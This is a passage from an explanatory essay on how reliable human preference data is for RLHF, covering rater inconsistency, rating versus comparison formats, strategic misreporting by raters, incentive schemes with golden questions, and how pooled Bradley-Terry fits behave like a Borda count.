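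The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 raters and only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of these pairs equivalent and expected the prompts in the other four to receive different scores. For example, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades, and its partner asks more broadly about students' personal details. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher has done what the researchers expected, but the pair still counts towards the 35.7%. According to the appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs were of this kind. A stricter count gives 78 cases, or 11.6%. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

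In the 44 clearest cases, all from PRISM, a rater scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores were 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by type.

| Type of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
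| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are. They also used the content of a reply to decide its type. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That pattern follows largely from the definition and isn't independent evidence for the theory, since an unstable preference and a missing one can produce the same scores.

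All of this evidence concerns scores, but RLHF mostly uses comparisons. A rater whose scores on a 100-point scale are inconsistent may still choose the same one of two replies every time.

### Which errors average out

A developer might accept that single answers are unreliable but still expect the errors to average out across many raters. Whether the errors average out depends on how people without a preference respond when they have to answer.

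Suppose 60% of raters prefer houseplant answer A to answer B and pick it 80% of the time, while the other 40% have no preference. If that 40% pick at random, A wins 68% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model still ranks A first, but it estimates a gap of 0.75 instead of the 1.39 it would estimate from only the raters with a preference. If the 40% save effort by picking the longer answer, and B is longer, A wins only 48% of the comparisons. The model then ranks B first, and collecting more comparisons will make this wrong result look more certain.

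Both patterns may be present in the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
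| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters gave very different scores to the two software prompts, but the differences cancelled out, so the averages are almost the same. The averages for the reactor prompts are 15 points apart, and adding raters would not close the gap. The gap may not be an error, though, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt is about ignoring alarms and the second is about getting more power from the reactor, so a careful rater might reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage.

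Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters bias harm judgements downward. For each rater, they measured how much scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation expected among random prompts scored by the same rater. The more consistent half of raters, those with ratios below the median, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, removing high-inconsistency raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in the appendix, which used random samples of five raters, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

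The ratio compares a rater's scores for different prompts, so it doesn't measure instability. If it did, these findings would seriously undermine the case for averaging. One rater might score five privacy prompts at 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while another scores them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some seem much worse than others. The second rater's scores vary far more and have a lower average, 50 against 94, yet both raters might give the same scores a month later. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can decide which requests count as harmful, but it is weak evidence that unstable answers caused the changes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

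A developer could also build the inconsistencies into the model of errors, for instance by estimating a separate error size for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, and that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on this as a weak preference. But they object that a single noise model doesn't separate a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording that the system should not learn. The objection is strongest for features that a developer never varies. If the interface randomises and records the position of each answer, a model can estimate and remove a preference for the left side, but it can't remove the effect of an instruction that every rater read in the same words.

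High reliability in pooled data doesn't show whether the question helped to make the preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 would be perfect. But both halves came from the same interface, so any effect it had on everyone would appear in both and raise the reliability.

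Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may just be clicking through the task. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. That variation does not rule out inattention, because attention may lapse more easily on a greeting than on a political question. Clearer tasks and better screening would reduce inattention, but they would not help when attentive raters have no opinion to report. Screening by background would probably achieve little, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted which raters had high ratios.

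### The same comparison, three days later

Repeating a comparison tests stability more directly than matching similar prompts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to memories about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

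The stable-value view can explain these results. Someone who independently picks the better answer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases, by the calculation used earlier for two raters, and larger gaps in value should lead to steadier choices. But the view that raters form preferences on the spot also predicts that slight preferences will change more often, so the pattern fits both views. With only 29 slight preferences, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

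The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements. Dropping the rest makes the data more consistent, but it could also remove the questions that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues, those on which people are torn.

Other judgements are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They later saw some pairs again in reversed order, and every second score was within one point of the first. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since two different raters also came that close in 78% to 84% of cases. Similarity is also a more factual matter than preference. Still, the result shows that some judgements about AI outputs change little after a substantial delay and a reversal of order.

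Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would be expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset. Repeating 500 of 10,000 comparisons would add 5% to the labelling cost and be enough to measure a repeat rate of 68% to within about four percentage points.

### Whether scores and comparisons agree

Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals suggest a way to test whether a rater holds a stable value for each answer without repeating any question. If the rater does, scoring the answers separately should put them in the same order as comparing them directly.

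In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early version of this test on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Human raters scored answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers separately collected comparisons of the same answers, with an option to call them equal. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each pair also won the comparison. The scores and comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of 500 cases. The table breaks down the results.

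| Result of scoring and comparing the same two answers | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same answer preferred both times | 27.3% |
| Equal both times | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

Three quarters of the disagreements involve a tie in only one format. The coarseness of a seven-point scale can explain many of these, since two answers can both deserve a 6 even when one is slightly better. Clear reversals are less common, but they make up about a third of the cases with a preference in both formats. Ordinary disagreement between raters also contributes. A fourth rater's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even counting it as half a match when only one side said "equal".

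Pairs on which the formats gave different results also tended to be closer in quality, as we would expect if the differences were random error. But raters' explanations suggest that the format influenced what they paid attention to. In one example, raters comparing two answers favoured a dense one and found the other dull, while raters scoring the answers marked the dense one down heavily because it was dense and seemed not to follow the instructions.

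The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human data was too scarce. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the best one. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. That difference is too small to show that the order reversed, but the comparison-trained model's six-point lead disappeared. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format could overestimate how much users will notice the improvement.

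In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, so differences between groups of people could not explain any mismatch. They gave 33 computer science students a total of 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference dataset. Each student scored the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers and marked the preference as slight or strong. The students' own scores and comparisons matched exactly in 60% of cases. Counting a tie as compatible with either preference raised the match to 88%, and only the remaining 12% were clear reversals.

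By comparison, two students using the same format matched exactly in 54% of cases when scoring and 59% when comparing. So a student's answers in the two formats differed almost as often as two students' answers in the same format. No one answered the same question twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch between formats may be ordinary inconsistency. The 68% repeat rate in the memory study suggests this share could be large, although the two studies handled ties differently.

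Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters disagreed on different questions in different formats. Of the pairs on which two raters disagreed strongly in one format, only about a quarter also produced strong disagreement in the other. If the difficulty lay in the questions themselves, the overlap should have been larger. This is probably the study's best evidence that the format helps to shape the judgement, though with two raters per question, many strong disagreements would be due to chance and would not recur even in the same format.

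The study also did not support the usual claim that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Agreement between raters was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons that also recorded strength of preference, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found comparisons more reliable than experts' direct scores for measuring several social science concepts. It adds that many studies of one format do not properly test the other.

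Ratings and comparisons agree much more closely when developers pool the judgments of several raters. For NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters compared answers that already had helpfulness scores. Their preferences correlated with the score differences at 0.90. When two answers had the same score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale. This supports the stable-value view, on which both formats measure the same thing and one is more precise.

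This view matters in practice to anyone who wants to combine formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) presents a method for combining thumbs-up ratings with comparisons. The method allows the two formats to differ in accuracy and effort, but assumes that a single value for each item produces both kinds of answer. If the formats draw on different considerations, the combined estimate will mix them in proportions that depend on how often the developer used each format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev merged their scores and comparisons, overall agreement hardly changed, and on the clearer cases it fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

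### Best and worst of four

Best-worst questions are a compromise between comparisons and full rankings. The rater sees a small group of options, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, the developer learns that A beats the other three and that B and C both beat D. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out that these two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

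The usual score for an option is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

An option that appears eight times, wins five times and loses once scores 0.5. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used this method to measure the intensity of praise in chatbot replies, with 718 questions about groups of four sentences. The study used it because earlier research had found it more consistent than direct scoring for fine distinctions.

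That is a reason to use best-worst questions to measure a property such as intensity, but it's less clear that they would work as well for preferences. People who pick the most and least intense sentences look for the same quality both times, while a rater picking the best and worst answers may use different standards, such as thoroughness for the best and tone for the worst. In the biodiversity study, two people agreed more often on the worst text than on the best, though the researchers suspect this was due to a peculiarity of their data. Showing more options at once also makes the answers more open to decoy and compromise effects, which two-option questions avoid.

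### The order in which raters see things

Order effects are easy to measure because an interface can randomise the order and record it. In the NVIDIA dataset, raters favoured the answer they saw second by 5.1 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this bias equals a value gap of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 between houseplant answers A and B, so it could decide a close comparison but not an obvious one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contrasts this bias with biases of 25 to 75% in AI judges. When four answers appear in random order, each position should receive a quarter of the first places if position has no effect. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses this to check for position effects in rankings by humans and simulated users.

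Randomising the positions of the answers does not control for the order of the questions. Research on labelling hate speech and offensive language has found that the structure of the task and the order of the items change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* reports that these choices also affect how well a model trained on the labels performs. That study collected category labels, not preferences between chatbot answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to RLHF.

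### What the instructions and the selection of raters decide

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that a developer fixes much of the result before anyone reads a prompt, by choosing the raters and telling them what counts as good. They describe RLHF as a survey, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and as content moderation, because the result determines what a chatbot may say.

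D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF, viewed as a survey, falls short of established standards. Survey researchers have to say which population their respondents represent and show that their questions measure the intended concept, but RLHF developers often do neither. They tell raters how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge disagreements, so the data contains fewer differences of opinion than the raters might have expressed. Viewed as content moderation, RLHF has a different weakness. Its rules reach the model through thousands of comparisons, which makes them hard for outsiders to find and therefore harder to criticise than published rules about forbidden content.

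When selecting raters for InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates' ability to recognise sensitive material by checking whether they flagged the same passages as the researchers did. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and used the answers to assemble a team that covered many areas. Both steps are reasonable ways to find competent raters, but they also make it more likely that the raters will share the researchers' sense of what is offensive.

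D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a close reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. This method can show what the company disclosed and how its stated reasons changed, but not how much different instructions would have altered the data. Measuring that would require an experiment in which comparable groups of raters judge the same answers under different instructions. InstructGPT's change of priorities, from helpfulness in training to truthfulness and harmlessness in evaluation, would have been a natural subject for such an experiment.

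Fixing the answer in advance is a fault only if the raters are supposed to supply their own values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give raters: extending the designers' judgement to more cases, providing evidence, and having authority over how the system should behave. Detailed instructions and selection for agreement suit the first role but are harder to defend in the other two, because a rater who has learned the designers' standard can no longer provide independent evidence about it or overrule it. According to the paper, developers often explain these choices only partly or not at all, so a reader of a technical report may not be able to tell which role the raters had.

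## The view that raters answer with the learner in mind

A rater who knows that a chatbot will learn from their choices may choose based on how it will be affected. For example, someone who prefers answer A about houseplants might still pick the longer answer B because they think chatbots are generally too brief. On this view, a developer who treats the choice as a report of the rater's values can draw the wrong conclusion about them, even if those values are stable and the rater makes no mistakes.

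What a rater can do in this way depends on their design awareness, which is what they know or believe about how their answers will be used, which learner will use them, and what checks will apply. False beliefs count too, because raters also act on those. The table lists four things a rater may know.

| What the rater knows | What the rater might do |
|---|---|
| The answers train an AI | Pick the answer that seems most instructive |
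| How the learner interprets an answer | Choose so that the learner draws the intended conclusion |
| The developer pools the answers with other people's | Exaggerate, to outweigh people who disagree |
| Some questions are checks | Take care over likely checks and guess on the rest |

A rater who knows that their choices train a chatbot, but not how it interprets them, can mislead it while trying to help. To teach the chatbot that answer A is slightly better than answer B, they might pick A every time the pair appears. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a value gap of 0.5 corresponds to about 62 wins in 100, so 100 wins would suggest a much larger gap. To convey a gap of 0.5, the rater would have to deliberately pick B about 38 times in 100, which few people would think of doing.

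### Teaching the learner

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish literal people from pedagogic ones. When comparing answers, a literal rater picks the one they like better, with some error. Most choice models assume this, including the one in the reward-rational choice framework. A pedagogic rater picks the answer that would best show a literal-minded learner what the rater wants. The learner can interpret the rater's choices as literal or pedagogic, and may be wrong either way.

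One of Milli and Dragan's examples, about whether a robot may walk on grass, adapts easily to chatbots. Suppose a learner must infer whether a rater minds slang, and starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely. It shows the rater two answers that are identical except that one contains slang. A rater who minds slang always picks the plain answer. A literal rater who doesn't mind slang picks each answer half the time, while a pedagogic rater who doesn't mind it always picks the answer with slang, to show that slang is fine.

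If the rater picks the plain answer, a learner that assumes a literal rater puts the probability that the rater minds slang at two thirds, while a learner that assumes a pedagogic rater puts it at one. The table shows the average squared error of these probabilities, where lower is better.

| Actual rater | Learner assumes a literal rater | Learner assumes a pedagogic rater |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 0.06 | 0 |
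| Literal | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The best result comes when the rater is pedagogic and the learner correctly assumes so. But mistaking a pedagogic rater for a literal one does much less harm (0.06) than mistaking a literal rater for a pedagogic one (0.25). The first mistake makes the learner's conclusions too weak, and the second makes them too strong.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any task where the person and the learner share the same goal. The proof has three steps:

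1. With a pedagogic person, a learner that expects one does at least as well as a learner that expects a literal person, because it has the right model.
2. With a learner that expects a literal person, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because helping that learner is the purpose of teaching.
3. With a literal person, a learner that expects one does at least as well as a learner that expects teaching, again because it has the right model.

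Together, these steps rank all four combinations and put the literal person with the pedagogic learner last. The proof holds even if people teach imperfectly, as long as their attempts to teach do no worse than literal behaviour would.

The proof compares the two mistakes, so it doesn't rule out assuming that raters are pedagogic when most are known to be. In the slang example, that assumption gives the lower average error when more than 60% of raters are pedagogic. Developers rarely know the proportion, which is a good reason to keep the literal assumption.

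Data from an earlier experiment with 60 people support this caution. Participants moved across a grid where tiles of each colour could be safe or unsafe. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points scored by another person who would learn from their route. Milli and Dragan had a program infer from each route which colours were safe. Consistent with the proof, the program did significantly worse when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they weren't. The literal assumption also did slightly better for the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant.

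Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. Only 70% of people in the teaching group fit the model of teaching better than the literal model. In simulations with that mix, the accuracy of the program that expected teaching fell to 90%, still higher than the literal program's. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways that the researchers could not identify. These results may exaggerate how much the assumption matters in RLHF, because a route across a grid offers far more ways to teach than a choice between two answers.

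Improving the model of how people teach may not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. A model can misjudge how often people give answers with an obvious meaning and still interpret those answers correctly. Inferences get worse when the model misreads ambiguous answers, which may be too few to affect its overall predictive accuracy much. Milli and Dragan suggest building learners that are easier for people to teach, which is related to teaching raters the learner's preference model.

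### Misreporting to outweigh other raters

Treating raters as teachers assumes that they want the same result as the developer. But when a developer pools answers from people who disagree, a rater may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose three raters want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 5 and 6 sentences long, and the chatbot uses the mean of the lengths they ask for. If they report what they want, the mean is 4.3. If the third rater asks for 10 sentences instead, it rises to 5.7, much closer to the 6 they want. If the chatbot used the median, the length would be 5, and the third rater couldn't raise it by asking for more. Asking for fewer than 5 would only lower it. The rater who wants 2 sentences couldn't lower the median either. A learning rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference, whatever the others report. In this example, the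 median is strategyproof and the mean is not.

Raters in RLHF don't usually state the length they want, but they can exaggerate their preference through their choices. A rater who wants 6 sentences could pick a 10-sentence answer over a 6-sentence one, or always pick the longer answer when they only slightly prefer it.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their setting, each rater judges a fixed set of comparisons and follows the Bradley-Terry model. An answer's value to a rater is a sum of known features, weighted by that rater's own weights. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights, to get a final system that is better by their real ones. The developer wants the system with the highest average value across raters.

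The researchers call a method strategyproof if no rater can get more expected value than by answering according to their real weights, whatever data the other raters supply. They define misreporting by the weights, not by individual clicks, so that a rater who corrects an accidental choice does not count as strategic.

Adding up the raters' estimated values is not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. In a simple example with chatbot answers, one rater cares only about thoroughness and another only about friendliness. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and a second scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on friendliness. If both raters report honestly, the balanced answer wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like thoroughness, the balanced answer's reported total drops to 0.5.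 The thorough answer then wins, giving the first rater a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same lie works against a method that tries to protect the worst-off rater.

A single strategic rater can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose nine raters would each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, and a tenth would gain 0.01 from B and nothing from A. If the tenth rater claims to gain 10 from B, a method that adds up the reported values chooses B, and the group's total value falls from 9 to 0.01. A loss this large is possible only if the method accepts reports of preferences much stronger than those of the honest raters.

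The method in this example estimates each rater's values separately before adding them up. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, so a rater who supplies a tenth of the choices has less influence. The nine honest raters would pick A over B 73% of the time. If the tenth rater always picked B, A would still win 66% of all comparisons. But ordinary RLHF can also reward misreporting. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores follow each answer's total win rate, so a rater who wants A to come first can lower the score of A's main rival by choosing a weak answer over that rival.

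### The price of a strategyproof rule

Developers could switch to a strategyproof method, such as the median for answer length, but strategyproof methods can perform poorly in general. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the average value any such method achieves with k raters can be as low as 1/k of the best possible.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite outcome. A related theorem covers rules that involve chance. The same limits apply to a strategyproof learning method because it could serve as a voting rule.

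A dictatorship can leave the group much worse off. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Each rater values every other answer at 0. The shared second choice would give the group a total of 9.9, but a dictatorship would pick the dictator's favourite, which gives a total of 1.

The median avoids this result in the example about length because each rater has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. The theorem covers rules that have to work for any preferences.

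Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that uses medians under a different restriction. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits a rater's choices. It has four steps:

1. The developer estimates each rater's feature weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out the range of weights that are still plausible given the limited data.
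3. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across raters, and repeats this for every plausible combination of weights.
4. The developer judges each candidate system by the plausible medians least favourable to it, and trains the system that does best by this cautious standard.

The crucial assumption is that the system can adjust every feature independently. The best system is then as friendly as possible if the median weight on friendliness is positive, and as unfriendly as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so a rater who likes friendliness gains nothing by exaggerating how much, and pretending to dislike it can only make the system less friendly. Raters may still exaggerate, but the researchers show that this doesn't weaken their guarantee. The assumption that features are independent is hard to accept for language models, since an answer can't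 be both as short and as thorough as possible.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons also have to cover all the features well, because otherwise a false report could lead to a system very different from the best one.

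The guarantee on the quality of the system is weaker. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the shortfall from the best average value is at most of the order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best system. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant. The 3,603 raters of Community Alignment made about 65 choices each. At that scale the bound is far too loose to be useful, though the method might do better than its bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments.

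The first term also depends on the median and the average of the raters' weights getting closer as the developer adds raters. This happens if the weights are spread evenly around their average, but not always. If 60% of raters mildly like jokes (a weight of 1) and 40% strongly dislike them (a weight of −3), the median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many raters there are. The method would add as many jokes as possible, although this makes the group worse off on average. Exaggerating has little effect on the median because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, but this also means that it leaves out strong feelings that are real.

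### Paying raters to take care

Raters can also act strategically by saving effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges a question carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The rater chooses η by weighing the expected pay against the effort, and the developer can't observe η. These coin flips, like random picks by raters who have no preference, make the gaps between answers look smaller but don't change their order.

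Having an expert answer some of the same questions is a poor way to measure a rater's care when the comparisons are close. If a careful rater and an expert each have a 62% chance of preferring A, they agree only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If both have a 95% chance, they agree about 90% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues used reward models to approximate people's preferences and estimated how many expert checks it would take to tell careful raters from less careful ones. Even under ideal conditions, three of the four datasets required between 100 and 500 checks per rater. The researchers note that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the rating.

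They recommend showing raters some questions twice instead. In their model, the probability of giving the same answer both times is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unsteady careful raters are. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their answers and a coin-flipper 50%. The difference is the same for close questions as for easy ones, because the model attributes close results to people who disagree with each other but are each fairly consistent.

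If individual raters waver instead, the advantage disappears. A careful rater who has a 62% chance of picking A each time will repeat their choice only 53% of the time. The 68% repeat rate in the memory study would imply a δ of 0.64 if all its participants were fully careful and every change was a reversal. Paying for consistency could then penalize careful people who have no settled preference. It could also reward a rater who always picks the longer answer, since they would make the same choice every time without reading anything.

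A common contract pays raters a base amount plus a bonus for passing the checks, which encourages them to do just enough to pass. Suppose a developer repeats 100 questions and pays the bonus for at least 80 consistent answers. With δ at 0.1, a rater can guess on 18% of the questions and still pass about 98% of the time. Adding checks makes this worse if the pass mark stays at 80%. With 400 repeated questions, luck matters less, so a rater can guess on about 25% and have the same chance of passing. The developer would have to raise the pass mark along with the number of checks.

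Liu, Wang and colleagues compare pay schemes with what the developer could achieve if it could see how careful each rater was. They prove that with n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), when raters get a single bonus for reaching a pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reach the same rates in a more general model, but see an advantage in the bonus because a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over the level of care that raters choose. Both papers assume that raters dislike financial risk and that the developer knows how they weigh money against effort.

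Golden questions are check questions whose answers the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary ones. They find candidates by picking the comparisons where a reward model most strongly favors one option, which human experts can then review. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of cases where it was most confident.

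They tried this with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater answered nine questions about which of two answers was safer. Two of the questions were checks, and raters earned a bonus only if they got both right. For half the raters, the checks were golden questions that looked ordinary, while for the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions.

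| Type of check | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters somewhat better, but with 45 people in each condition, the four-point advantage could be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence about whether hidden checks make people work harder, since a check can identify careless raters without changing what they do. The researchers had chosen the other seven questions because their answers were fairly clear, so the study doesn't show how raters treat less clear ones.

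The two requirements for golden questions can conflict. If every check has an obvious answer, a rater who knows this can tell that a question without an obvious answer isn't a check, and guess on it. Repeated questions don't have this weakness, because any question can be repeated. Golden questions may also encourage raters to give the answer they think the developer expects, which is a problem if the developer wants to know what raters themselves value.

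### Whether paid raters care about the model

One objection to this view is that most paid raters have little stake in the final model and know little about it. They may never use it, and those who work for a vendor may not know which model their answers will train. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that developers mix each rater's answers with other people's and often with AI-generated data, which makes it hard to trace a model's quality back to one rater. This mixing also makes it hard for raters to see or predict their own influence.

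The objection is much stronger against teaching and misreporting than against the models of effort. A rater paid by the task saves time by guessing, whatever happens to the AI being trained, so having no stake in it makes carelessness more likely. A small stake doesn't guarantee honesty either. Picking B instead of A takes no extra work, so a rater with strong political opinions, for example, may misreport for even a slight chance of influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of raters who misreport to reinforce narratives they favour.

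Some raters also have far more influence than the objection assumes. About 20 people supplied 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's early dataset, or 4% each on average. People who rate a chatbot they use themselves have a direct stake in it, and an organised group of users could have an effect that no member would have alone. The objection fails most clearly for someone whose chatbot adapts to their feedback alone. That person has no need to exaggerate to outvote other raters, but has a strong reason to teach the chatbot. They can also see from its next answers whether it has learned what they meant.

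## Whether pooled choices recover what a divided group values

Raters disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them, which works well if raters share values and disagree only by mistake. If their values differ, the answer that wins most of the pooled choices may not be the one they value most on average.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about houseplants. 70% of them value answer A above answer B by 1, and the other 30% value B above A by 4. The average value of A minus B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B is better on average by 0.5. Each rater makes one comparison and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

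| Share of raters | Preference | Chance of picking A | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | A by 1 | 73.1% | +23.1 points |
| 30% | B by 4 | 1.8% | −48.2 points |

A wins 51.7% of the pooled comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by about 0.07.

The error comes from the logistic curve, which compresses strong preferences. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's but moves the win rate only about twice as far from 50%. Even if the minority preferred B by 40, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons. Fitting the model doesn't undo the compression, because the developer converts the win rate back into a gap only after the groups are pooled. To recover the average value, the developer would have to convert each group's win rate separately and then average the gaps.

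### What a pooled fit estimates instead

When raters compare every pair equally often, a pooled fit orders answers by their average win rate, as in the earlier example of near-duplicates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify this as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, even though it skips the reward model.

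The Borda count can rank options differently from their average value even when the majority preference on every pair matches the average-value ranking. Suppose A beats B in 51% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. B's win rates add up to 139% and A's to 111%, so the pooled fit puts B first. Yet A wins a majority against each rival and could also have the highest average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling gives the right order for some divided groups, those where raters' departures from the average value are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer. Differences between people then act like the random errors in Thurstone's model. The houseplant example breaks this condition because its disagreement is lopsided, with many mild preferences on one side and a few strong ones on the other.

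### Why one comparison per rater is not enough

If each rater makes only one comparison, a better method of fitting the data cannot solve the problem. Suppose that in another group everyone prefers A by about 0.07. A would win 51.7% of comparisons there too, although the average value favours A in this group and B in the first. Since the two groups would produce the same data, no method can pick the better answer for both.

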